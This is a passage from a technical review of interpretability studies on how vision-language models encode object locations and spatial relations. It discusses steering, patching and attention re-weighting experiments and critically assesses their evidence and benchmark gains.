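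In the middle layers of the models studied, the IDs formed an approximate grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction. The vectors for the words "left" and "right" were near the IDs of the leftmost and rightmost cells, respectively. In some models, however, the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated, so these models may not fully distinguish the two axes. The question "Is there an x or y in the image?" produced much the same IDs as a question about left and right, so the representation of an object word includes the object's location even when the question doesn't ask for it.

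### From position codes to spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues also sketch how such IDs could arise. They assume that the vector of patch p is a sum of content s_p and position,

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p),

where ψ(p) is the position code and P a fixed matrix. They also assume that the word "cup" attends almost entirely to the patch that shows the cup. One attention step then adds W_out W_V x_p to the word's state, where W_V and W_out are the attention head's value and output matrices. The content is the same wherever the cup lies, so subtracting the mean over all places removes it and leaves

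Δ(i, j) ≈ M(ψ(i, j) − ψ̄), with M = W_out W_V P,

where ψ̄ is the average position code. The spatial ID would then be a linear copy of the position code.

To test this, they fitted the spatial IDs of three models to position codes. With two directions, the fit explained 46% of the variation in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 61% in both Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With three, it explained 85%, 87% and 90%, respectively. They suggest the third direction is radial, but the fit has no constant term, so one direction may only be fitting an average.

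These numbers are weaker support than they look, because they come from the same data used for the fit, and any two sets of vectors that vary smoothly over one grid will fit each other fairly well. For Qwen, the test used a position code made of sines and cosines of a single running number, whereas the model's encoder uses separate rotations for rows and columns. That encoder also never adds a position vector to its patches, so the first assumption holds only if earlier layers have already built location into the patch vectors. Kang and colleagues found comparable IDs for time in two video models that receive timestamps only as text, a case the sketch doesn't cover.

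### Steering eleven models

Kang and colleagues tested whether the IDs affect answers by adding the ID of one cell to an object word and subtracting the ID of the mirrored cell. They used 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters and chose the IDs most likely to reverse the answer to each COCO-spatial question. This reversed a median of about 64% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

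They scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector. Subtracting the opposite ID makes the change even larger, because the IDs of opposite sides point in roughly opposite directions. The total can reach ten times the original length, although they argue that the subtraction keeps the length under control. They also reported the three layers where the IDs worked best and used those same layers for the random vectors, which favours the IDs. The gap of about 35 points between the IDs and the random vectors is still large enough to show that the direction matters.

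Another comparison shows that the choice of word also matters. The researchers extracted one set of IDs from the object words and another from the words "left" and "right" in the question, then added each set at both places. The table gives the percentage of successful steering attempts.

| Model | Object-word IDs added to object words | Object-word IDs added to "left" and "right" | "Left"/"right" IDs added to object words | "Left"/"right" IDs added to "left" and "right" |
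|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81 | 48 | 51 | 19 |
| Qwen 7B | 72 | 48 | 39 | 6 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46 | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48 | 15 | 19 | 8 |

In LLaVA, horizontal IDs didn't change answers about above and below, and vertical IDs didn't change answers about left and right. Vertical IDs did change answers about depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests that this model bases its answers about depth partly on height in the picture. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "in front" or "behind", so it isn't clear whether the model follows the usual cue that higher objects are farther away.

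### The route through the question's words

If the object words carry the location, the last token of the prompt could read it from them without using the image tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-4B. At every layer, they replaced the states of the question's words with those from a run on a second picture with a different answer. The last token could then read one answer from the image tokens and another from the words.

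The researchers used this method for three tasks: naming the relation between two objects, locating a single object in the picture, and recognising an object. The table shows how often the answer followed the words. The next column gives accuracy when random noise replaced the picture and only the question's words came from a normal run. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in points, after they blocked attention from the last token to the image or from the question's words to the image.

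| Task and pictures | Answer follows the words (%) | Accuracy from the words alone (%) | Last token can't attend to the image | Question's words can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, synthetic | 98 | 100 | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relation, natural | 91 | 95 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Place in the picture, synthetic | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Place in the picture, natural | 90 | 96 | +3.6 | −18.3 |
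| Object recognition, synthetic | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Object recognition, natural | 3 | 82 | +1.4 | −2.7 |

Spatial relations reach the answer mainly through the question's words. When the model recognises an object, however, the last token gets information directly from the image tokens. Blocking this direct route doesn't hurt recognition, because the question's words contain enough information for the model to recognise the object without it. An experiment that only blocked attention would therefore have missed the direct route.

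The results for an object's place in the picture help explain which route the model takes. The synthetic pictures for that task contain a single shape, so the model doesn't need to find the right one. The relation task adds a second shape, and natural photographs contain many objects. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may need to find the named object first in cluttered scenes. If so, it may use the words whenever it has to pick out one object among several, even if the question isn't about a relation.

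The pattern for relations also held in larger models. The answer followed the words for 80% of synthetic and 99% of natural pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B, and for 100% and 99% in Qwen3-VL-32B. InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a similar but weaker pattern. But LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 28.5% of the synthetic relation questions correctly, so its results on those pictures mean little.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Cui, Prakash and colleagues, who changed answers by swapping strips of image tokens well into the language model's later layers. But their models had to name the colour of a square next to another square. Salazar and colleagues point out that the last step of this task is to recognise an attribute, for which the last token takes information from the image tokens again.

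### Indices that don't depend on the object

The colour task requires the model to find a place first and then look up what is there. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, describe how seven Qwen and LLaVA models do this. They gave each model a picture of, say, a red square and a blue circle and had it continue the sentence "This image contains a red square and a". In Qwen2-VL, the process had three steps, each carried out by different attention heads:

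1. In layers 12 to 16, heads at the words "red square" find the matching object in the image and bring back an index of its place.
2. In layers 18 and 19, heads at the last token select the index of the object that the sentence hasn't mentioned yet.
3. In layers 20 to 27, other heads use this index to fetch "blue" and "circle" from the image tokens there.

Assouel and colleagues call the index a position ID. It is a learned vector, unrelated to the ids that the language model assigns to its tokens. It is also content-independent, meaning the same vector marks a place whatever object is there.

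Patching supports this description. The researchers swapped the two objects in a second picture, kept the sentence the same, and copied the outputs of the second-step heads from that run into the original one. This pushed the model towards "red", because the copied index pointed to the place that the red square occupied in the original picture. The missing object was the blue circle in both runs, so copying the outputs would have changed nothing if the heads had carried the object's identity.

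In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an earlier version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) exchanged the indices of two objects in the image tokens. They calculated the average difference between the attention keys at two places, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. When asked for the colour of one shape, Qwen2-VL-7B then gave the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The 2026 paper reports that a similar exchange was highly effective in six models, even though the researchers made it before the language model applied its rotary code to the keys. The index is therefore already in the image tokens' content, which fits the evidence that location comes mainly from the encoder.

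Editing the indices also worked on photorealistic pictures of two animals, with success rates above 79% for all three kinds of head in all seven models. These rates are the best from a search over different strengths and numbers of heads, so they are somewhat optimistic.

In the Qwen models, the index mainly marks a place relative to the other objects. The researchers drew four objects in a two-by-two block and moved the block around a larger grid. The states at the last token followed an object's place in the block more closely than its place in the picture. This pattern was weaker in the LLaVA models. Cui, Prakash and colleagues likewise found that the image tokens contain information about both an object's rank in a row and its actual column.

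The mechanism works less well when objects share colours and shapes, probably because "red" then matches several places. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly completed 99% of the descriptions of nine distinct objects, but only 89% when the objects were similar. With 16 objects, the figures were 79% and 59%. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state for the same target place in pictures of distinct objects. This raised accuracy on similar objects to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16, recovering about half of the loss. The result shows that an unclear index causes some of the errors, but the method isn't a practical repair because choosing the replacement requires knowing where the missing object is.

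Adding indices taken from the sentence-completion task also improved five models' answers to questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" a named object. The indices must have pointed to the correct object for accuracy to rise, so the experiment again supplied part of the answer. The improvement still suggests that models use one kind of index for both tasks. The spatial IDs at object words may be these same indices, since heads write the indices to those words in middle layers, but the experiments don't compare the two sets of vectors.

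### Which object is the subject

The answer to a question about left and right depends on which object is the subject, as well as where the objects are. If a cup is to the left of a plate, the answer is "left" when the cup is the subject and "right" when the plate is. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) studies how models represent these roles. A vision-language model received each scene as either a picture or a written description, and the text-only language model it was built from received the description.

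The first tests measure whether a model changes its answers when it should. A model passes the location test if it answers correctly both before and after the two objects swap places. It passes the role test if it answers correctly both before and after the subject and the reference object are swapped in the question. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of single questions about What'sUp photographs correctly, but passed only 78.3% of the location tests and 81.0% of the role tests.

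Activation patching on scenes with three objects showed where each change takes effect. When locations were exchanged, the states that restored the original answer were first in the image tokens, then in the object words and finally in the last token. When roles were exchanged, patching the image tokens, which come before the question, had no effect. Patching was most effective at the object words and the last token.

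Song and colleagues then extracted location vectors from the object words and swapped the subject's vector with the reference object's. The table shows the percentage of answers that reversed when they made the swap at the most effective layer.

| Input | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Description, vision-language model | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
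| Description, original language model | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random vectors of the same length had a much weaker effect. The language models in the last row were never trained on images, yet they also attach locations to object words. Image training may build on a mechanism that the language model already has for text. But Song and colleagues' vectors differ between the settings, and the experiment doesn't show that the same heads attach the locations in both.

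To find a direction for roles, they compared the state of the same object word when the object was the subject and when it was the reference object. A simple comparison would mix role with word order, since the subject usually comes first. They therefore also used questions such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" and averaged over both forms:

d_role = average of ½ Σ_forms (h_subject − h_reference).

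Subtracting this direction from the subject's word and adding it to the reference object's word reduced the likelihood of the correct answer more than random changes of the same size did. Doing the opposite strengthened the roles. It was tested on What'sUp's table-and-chair photographs, using a layer and strength chosen on synthetic scenes. The share of role tests passed rose from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA, from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral, and from 96.1% to 96.6% for InternVL3.5.

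These gains are small, but they required no retraining and carried over from simple drawings to photographs. They suggest that weak roles cause a few of the errors in which a model gives the same relation after the subject and the reference object trade places. Most of LLaVA's and Pixtral's failures on the role test remained.

### Comparing two locations or storing a relation

There are two ways in which a model could get from these representations to "left". It could keep a location at each object word and compare the two when it answers:

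logit("left") − logit("right") ≈ w · (Δ_subject − Δ_reference).

Alternatively, the model could first form a state that means "the cup is left of the plate" and later turn it into a word. Song and colleagues favour the view that models compare the locations represented at the two object words according to their roles.

The order of the words supports part of this account. In "Is the cup to the left or to the right of the plate?", the vector at "cup" can't single out the cup's relation to the plate, because the question hasn't mentioned the plate yet. It can contain only the cup's location or its relations to things in the picture in general. The steering results also fit a stored location better than a stored answer word. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, moving the subject's ID changed answers about left and right, about "near" and "far", and about whether the subject was between two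 other objects.

But when there are only two objects, the model may not need to compare them. It can answer from an index that marks the cup as the left one of the pair. It can often answer just from which half of the picture the cup is in, and Cui, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that InternVL3-2B uses this shortcut. Salazar and colleagues' synthetic relation task has the same limitation, because the reference object is always in the centre. Kang and colleagues' formula for the answer also includes only one object's location.

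Scenes with three objects are more informative because, when the subject is in the middle, its own place doesn't determine whether it is left or right of the reference object. Five of the ten models that Song and colleagues tested passed every test on synthetic images, including scenes with three objects, so these models must take the reference object's place into account somehow.

Swapping the two objects' location vectors doesn't show how a model computes the relation between them. The answer should reverse whether the model subtracts one location from the other, uses only the subject's location, or forms a relation from both in a later layer. Shifting only the reference object's vector would be a better test of whether the model compares the locations. If it does, shifting both vectors by the same amount should leave the answer unchanged. To find a separate relation state, one could copy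 a state from a question about a cup and a plate into a yes-or-no question about a dog and a chair. If the answer changed according to the copied relation, the state would represent "left of" independently of the objects and the answer word.

The evidence therefore suggests that the model stores locations at the object words, carries a separate signal for the objects' roles, and combines the two before the last token produces the answer. It doesn't show whether the model forms a reusable relation when it combines them. Salazar and colleagues patched all the words of the question at once, so their results are consistent with either possibility. Words after the second object's name, such as "Answer with a single word", could already contain the finished relation.

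### Wrong locations at the object words

A model can answer wrongly because the location encoded at an object word is wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this on the errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B made on COCO-spatial. They measured the position of the hidden state at each object word along the horizontal and vertical directions, then compared the difference between the two objects with the true difference. In both models, wrong answers tended to occur when the encoded locations deviated towards the wrong order, so the later layers were at least partly relying on the information they received.

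To find out where the wrong locations came from, the researchers blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. When LLaVA answered wrongly, it was more sensitive to blurring outside the object than when it answered correctly, so they concluded that its encoder had probably failed to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they attributed its errors to the step that carries information from the image to the words.

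The diagnosis of LLaVA is doubtful. If the word "cup" attends to the wrong part of a well-encoded picture, the answer will also depend on that part. Adding the correct spatial IDs to the object words at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic pictures by 13.4%, which Kang and colleagues took as further support for their diagnosis. But adding the IDs would help whether the encoder had lost the location or attention had failed to carry it to the words. Li, Du and colleagues' result suggests the second explanation, since they answered far more left–right questions correctly with simple arithmetic on CLIP's patch vectors than LLaVA-1.5 did.

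Spatial IDs can also serve as a training signal. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on synthetic pictures and added a loss that rewarded the model for having the correct spatial ID at layer 11. They trained only the MLPs in the last six layers of the encoder. Accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91% after 3,200 steps, compared with 85% without the extra loss. The two versions performed equally well for the first 1,600 steps. The extra loss also gave the model information about where each object was, so other training on object locations might have helped just as much. The paper doesn't report repeated runs.

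### Directions that don't reach the answer

The state at the object word can encode the correct location without affecting the answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* tests this by asking ten models which quarter of the picture an object is in. The researchers shifted the state at the object word from one quarter towards another and measured how often the model switched to the intended answer, minus how often it did so after a random shift of the same length.

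In roughly the first eight layers, the shift had almost no effect in any model. The effect peaked at layer 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at layer 12 in Janus-Pro-7B, which showed the largest effect, 32.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues' mirror swaps at the object words also had an effect only in middle layers. So a location that is readable in an early layer may have no influence on the answer there, perhaps because the word receives the location from the image again in a later layer.

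The effect depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The table shows the effect in percentage points for three prompts: one asked for only the letter of the answer, one told the model to think step by step, and one asked it to describe where it saw the object. For each model, all three figures come from the layer where the last of these prompts worked best.

| Model | Letter only | Think step by step | Describe where the object is |
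|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0 | 10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0 | 40.3 |

The paper presents this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning stops information from passing from the object word to the answer, while visual descriptions let it pass. The Janus results seem to support the second point most strongly, but part of the model's large gain comes from the choice of layer. At the best layer for each prompt, the effects are 32.5 and 40.3 points.

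The zeros are also hard to interpret because the researchers measured the scores of the letters A to D for the very next token, and a model told to think step by step normally doesn't start with a letter. In a later check, they let three models write out their reasoning and measured the effect just before the answer letter. The shift again raised the score of the intended letter in all three. The location therefore still influenced the scores for the answer letters, at least weakly, but the check doesn't show how often the answer changed.

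Steering the location can also work at a different token. On another set of photographs, compared with a random shift, shifting the object word at layer 12 of InternVL3-8B changed 11.2% more answers, and adding the same direction at the last token at layer 20 changed 45.5% more. This fits the route from image to words to last token that Salazar and colleagues describe. Janus didn't follow this pattern. Steering had a large effect on its letter scores but didn't change the accuracy of its written answers, so changing a model's next-token scores doesn't always change what it goes on to write.

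### A preference for certain words

A model may also represent the objects' locations correctly and use them, but still answer wrongly because it is biased toward one spatial word. Suppose the locations contribute +1 to the score for "left" minus the score for "right" when the cup is on the left, and −1 when it is on the right. If a built-in bias toward "left" adds 1.5, the totals are 2.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the model answers "left" both times.

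The clearest case of such a fixed answer in Song and colleagues' tests came from the original Vicuna language models of LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6. Given text descriptions of synthetic scenes, they nearly always answered "left" or "above". Their accuracy was 50%, and they passed none of the location or role tests. Some biases of vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B's tendency to answer "left" too often, could come from their language models. But Qwen is built on a different language model, and the Vicuna models may simply have failed to interpret the descriptions.

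The model may prefer whichever option comes first, rather than the words "left" and "above" themselves. Questions of the form "to the left or right" name "left" first, and "above" usually comes before "below", so either preference would produce the same answers. Reversing the order of the options would separate the two explanations. Song and colleagues kept the order fixed within each pair of questions, which was sensible for testing locations and roles but doesn't show which explanation is right.

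## How attention is spread over the image, and what re-weighting it changes

Information about location can pass from the image to the words of the question only through attention. A model that attends to the wrong part of the image may therefore answer wrongly even if its encoder has recorded the information it needs. Researchers test this by comparing attention maps with the objects' positions, and by changing the attention weights to see whether the answers improve.

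### How much attention the image gets

*Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention, so the average text token got 81 times as much as the average image token. This ratio probably exaggerates how little the model uses the image, because language models often put a large share of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is.

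When Chen and colleagues increased LLaVA-1.5's attention to all image tokens, with a coefficient of up to 2, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on the table-and-chair half of What'sUp and from 73.1% to 70.9% on the tabletop half.

The total attention on the image also did little to predict which answers were right. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more total image attention than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. It was 70% on the table-and-chair photographs, but only 49% to 53% on the tabletop photographs and two sets of COCO questions.

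The location of the attention was a much better predictor. The researchers used the object detector YOLO to draw boxes around the objects and measured how well each layer's attention overlapped with them. On the table-and-chair photographs, the overlap had an AUROC of 52% in the first layer, 88% in the 14th, 95% in the 17th and 77% in the last.

This doesn't prove that misplaced attention caused the errors. LLaVA does much better on "left" and "right" in these photographs than on "on" and "under". If its attention also happens to overlap less with the objects in the "on" and "under" photographs, the overlap would predict errors just because it differs between relations. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would remove this problem. The link between overlap and errors was also weaker in some other cases, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to YOLO's mistakes, such as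 missed objects and badly drawn boxes.

### Sharpening and flattening attention

Chen and colleagues' method, AdaptVis, changes the attention scores according to how confident the model is:

1. The model answers as usual. Its confidence C is the probability it gives to that answer.
2. If C is below a threshold β, the method multiplies the last prompt token's attention scores for all image tokens by a factor α₁ below one. If C is above β, it uses a factor α₂ above one.
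3. The model answers again with the changed scores, which apply to every head in every layer.

The reasoning is that when a model's confidence is low, its attention may be in the wrong place and should be spread out, while high confidence is a reason to concentrate it. This adds little computation because only the last token's attention changes, so a program can keep the states of all earlier tokens and recompute just that one. A simpler version, ScalingVis, uses the same factor for every question.

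The factor multiplies attention scores before the softmax. Suppose the last token can attend to a cup, a patch of wall and one word of the question. The table shows two sets of scores that give the same weights when the factor is 1.

| Scores (cup, wall, word) | Factor | Weights (cup, wall, word) | Cup's share of the image attention | Image's share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.82 | 62% | 18% |
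| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 73% | 33% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 88% | 76% |
| −1, −2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.51 | 62% | 49% |
| −1, −2, 0 | 1 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 73% | 33% |
| −1, −2, 0 | 2 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.87 | 88% | 13% |

Doubling the scores concentrates the image attention on the cup in both cases. But because the word's score stays the same, the image's total share more than doubles in the first case and falls by more than half in the second. The method therefore changes both how concentrated attention is within the image and how much attention the image gets. Testing a version that kept the image's total share fixed would show which of the two matters.

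### The gains, and how the thresholds were chosen

The table shows accuracy in per cent. "One object" questions ask where an object is in the picture, and "two objects" questions ask for the spatial relation between two objects.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | One factor | AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | One factor | AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, table and chair | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
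| What'sUp, tabletop | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| COCO-spatial, one object | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| COCO-spatial, two objects | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| GQA-spatial, one object | 35.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| GQA-spatial, two objects | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| VSR | 62.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 62.7 |

The 50-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is for LLaVA-1.6 on the table-and-chair photographs. Nearly all of it comes from using a single factor, so it provides little evidence about whether measuring confidence helps. For LLaVA-1.5, however, the threshold accounts for most of the gain on What'sUp.

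On everyday photographs, the gains are at most 10 points and the threshold adds little. Confidence also predicts correct answers poorly there, with an AUROC of only 55% and 60% on the two COCO sets, compared with about 81% and 82% on the two halves of What'sUp.

Chen and colleagues chose the factors and the threshold separately for each test, using a random 20% of its questions. For the table-and-chair photographs, they used about 80 labelled examples from the same tripod series as the rest. When they applied one setting to LLaVA-1.5 on four tests (α₁ = 0.5, α₂ = 1.2, β = 0.3), accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the tabletop photographs and by about one point or less on the COCO sets. They present this as evidence that the method generalises, but accuracy on the table-and-chair photographs stayed at 60.3%, so the 24.6-point gain disappeared. They acknowledge in their limitations section that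 the best values vary with the data and the prompt.

The results are also weak evidence about 2026 models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already gets about 99% on two-option versions of the What'sUp questions, which leaves very little room for improvement. The effect is also probably smaller in newer models, because AdaptVis changes only the last token's attention, and Salazar and colleagues could block that token's attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-4B with almost no loss of accuracy on relations. It would be more natural to try re-weighting the attention of the object words, which carry the location.

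Attention can still be too diffuse in newer models. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's attention stayed spread out over visually complex images, even in deep layers. But the test questions were about text in the images, not spatial relations.

### Better looking or a cancelled bias

Even a real gain in accuracy needn't mean that the model has become better at finding objects. Let s be the score for "left" minus the score for "right". If e is the contribution of the objects' locations and b is a fixed bias, then

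s₁ = e + b when the cup is on the left, and s₂ = −e + b when it is on the right.

The scores for the two photographs determine both parts, since e = (s₁ − s₂)/2 and b = (s₁ + s₂)/2. In the earlier example of a model biased towards "left", the scores were 2.5 and 0.5, so e is 1 and b is 1.5. Either lowering b to zero or raising e to 2 corrects the wrong answer. Accuracy is the same either way, but only a larger e means the model uses the picture better.

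A method can also raise accuracy by replacing one default answer with another, if the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Of the 291 two-object questions in GQA-spatial, 137 have the answer "right", so a model that always answered "right" would score 47%. LLaVA-1.5 scores 48.1% with AdaptVis, so its 7-point gain on that test is only weak evidence that the method improves spatial reasoning.

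The stricter What'sUp score is a better check because it counts an object pair only when the model gets all four arrangements right, which a model with a fixed default never does. On the table-and-chair photographs, this score rose from 0 to 30.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 0 to 57.0% in LLaVA-1.6. With the shared setting, it rose only to 2.4% in LLaVA-1.5.

So the tuned models do distinguish the arrangements, but cancelling a bias could have the same effect. VCD, one of Chen and colleagues' baselines, contrasts the model's scores with those it gives without the image. This raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the table-and-chair photographs from 48.2% to 61.8%, which suggests that some of its errors came from a preference that doesn't depend on the picture. LLaVA-1.5 gained only 1.2 points.

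The threshold may also work partly because confidence differs between relations. The models were more confident when the correct answer was "left" or "right" than when it was "on", "under", "in front" or "behind". Accuracy rose with larger factors for the first group and with smaller factors for the second. If flattening attention raises the scores of "on" and "under", doing so only at low confidence would raise them mostly when those answers are more likely to be correct.

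The attention maps offer some support for the idea that re-weighting helps the model look at the image better. Flattening attention moved the model's focus to other parts of the What'sUp photographs, whereas sharpening it left the focus in much the same place in the everyday ones. But a changed map doesn't prove that e has grown. Calculating e and b before and after re-weighting would show whether it has, and this would require no new photographs because What'sUp already contains opposite arrangements.

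### Whether a model needs to locate the objects precisely

AdaptVis assumes that attending to the objects themselves helps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested how precisely a model has to locate them. They used 614 What'sUp photographs and asked each model to draw a box around each object and to name the relation. Just before the image tokens entered the language model, they replaced every token that touched one object with an average image token. In other versions, they also replaced a margin one token wide, or replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead.

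The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as percentages. Box accuracy is measured for the object whose tokens were replaced and averaged over three overlap thresholds.

| Tokens replaced | Share of the image | Box accuracy before | Box accuracy after | Relation accuracy | Relation accuracy, random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 96.1 | – |
| Subject | 4.2 | 84.5 | 19.6 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
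| Subject and margin | 6.7 | 84.5 | 2.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference object | 6.5 | 86.6 | 25.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Reference object and margin | 10.2 | 86.6 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 95.1 |

The model could no longer draw an accurate box, but it still named the relation. Liu and colleagues conclude that to name a relation, the model needs a coarse layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries. The LLaVA-1.5 results add little because both versions scored low on relations before any change. The 7B version scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing, and the 13B version scored 40.2%.

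The result for Qwen is good evidence that an exact box isn't a necessary step. It is weaker evidence about how much location information the model needs, for three reasons. The encoder has already spread information about the cup to nearby tokens, which may be why replacing the margin does more damage. The replaced tokens also form a blank patch exactly where the cup was, and randomly scattered replacements don't control for that. The other object is also still visible, and if the plate is on the right of a two-object photograph, the cup is probably on the left. Replacing both objects, or placing an equally large blank patch elsewhere, would be a stricter test.

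Blocking attention gave a different result. When the researchers stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens in every layer, accuracy on both tasks fell much more than when they blocked random tokens. The tokens at the object's location therefore do matter for relations. Replaced tokens can still gather information from earlier image tokens, or mark the location by being blank, but blocked tokens can't pass anything on to the question.

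The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Attention that falls approximately on the cup is enough to locate it roughly, and Chen and colleagues' overlap measure doesn't show that the model needs more precise attention.

Liu and colleagues also examined the layers at which location and relation appear. A probe for each image token's row and column did best at around layer 10 in Qwen. To find the relation, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the last token's state at an earlier layer. Accuracy stayed near chance until layer 19 and then rose to about 97%. This is consistent with the model computing location first, but the logit lens detects only information that already has the form of an answer word, so the model could have computed the relation earlier in another form.

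### The heads that carry the relation

To find the attention heads involved, Liu and colleagues erased the subject from a photograph and filled in the background. They then copied one head's output at the prompt's tokens from the original run into the run on the erased version. If L is the loss on the correct answer, the head's score is

mediation fraction = (L_erased − L_patched) / (L_erased − L_original).

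A score of 1 means that the head alone restores everything lost with the object. Most heads scored close to zero. In Qwen, the heads that mattered for relations were mostly in layers 16 to 20. The relation and box tasks shared only two of their ten highest-scoring heads, and three of their top 50.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads in its language model, so two random groups of 50 would also share about three. This chance-level overlap supports the view that the two tasks use different heads. However, the scores come from at most 50 pairs of photographs, and the effects for boxes were weak and scattered, so the overlap could also be small because the ranking is noisy. Removing the heads most important for boxes also lowered accuracy on relations considerably, so the two tasks share some processing.

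Other work also finds that a few heads do most of the locating. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) used three heads in each of ten models to find the object a phrase describes. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that few heads specialise in spatial tasks across several model families. Removing these specialised heads lowered accuracy, and amplifying them raised it without retraining.

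### Scaling what the heads contribute

AdaptVis changes where heads look. Scaling a head's output leaves its attention weights alone and changes how much the result counts. Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *ScAle*, learn a set of such scaling numbers for the last token, covering both attention and MLP outputs. In simplified form, the update at that token becomes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Σ_k a_k Attn_(ℓ,k) + m_ℓ MLP_ℓ,

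where k runs over the heads, and a_k and m_ℓ are learned. The original model stays frozen. The method trains only about 1,000 numbers, compared with millions in the usual lightweight fine-tuning, and adds almost nothing to the cost of a run. But unlike AdaptVis, it needs training, not just a few labelled examples for tuning.

The paper's largest gain, 134.1%, is relative, about what a model would gain by going from 30% to 70% accuracy. After training on 20% of SpatialEval, a synthetic benchmark, the method reached 76.8% on maps, 70.3% on mazes and 83.8% on grids. It reached 95.0% on the COCO questions from What'sUp and 93.5% on the GQA questions.

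Chowdhury and colleagues found that the method partly matched standard fine-tuning and preserved accuracy on non-spatial questions. Both results are consistent with either better use of the picture or a corrected bias. Some heads may add a signal that depends on location, which contributes to e, and others may push towards "left" whatever the picture shows, which contributes to b. Training could strengthen the first kind, weaken the second, or teach the model which answers are common in the benchmark. Repeating the test with blank images would help to distinguish these effects.

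*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* (2025) applies the same idea to hallucination. It rescales shallow-layer attention heads that mostly serve perception and deeper-layer heads that mostly serve reasoning.

### Combining answers over flips and swaps

Some methods leave the model's internals alone and ask the question more than once. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite two that use flipped images and swapped objects to check consistency without training. If I is the photograph, FI its mirror image, q the question and q′ the same question with the subject and reference object exchanged, a simple way to combine the four scores is

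S = ¼ [s(I, q) − s(FI, q) − s(I, q′) + s(FI, q′)].

The minus signs are there because a flip or a swap should reverse the answer, and doing both should restore it. Anything that adds the same amount for both photographs drops out, including a preference for the word "left" or for whichever option comes first, and an expectation based on the objects' names. With the earlier scores of 2.5 and 0.5, the flip alone gives (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1, so the answer is "left" for the original photograph and "right" for its mirror image. The model's use of the image hasn't improved, since e was already 1.

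How much this could help depends on the size of the bias. On CV-Bench's left–right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives the same answer to a photograph and its mirror image 46% of the time, and one of those two answers must be wrong. If the model answers about half of those questions correctly on the original photograph, combining the scores could raise its accuracy from 73% to at most about 96%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which repeats its answer on only 8.6% of questions, the same calculation gives a rise from 90% to at most about 94%. Both limits assume that e always has the correct sign.

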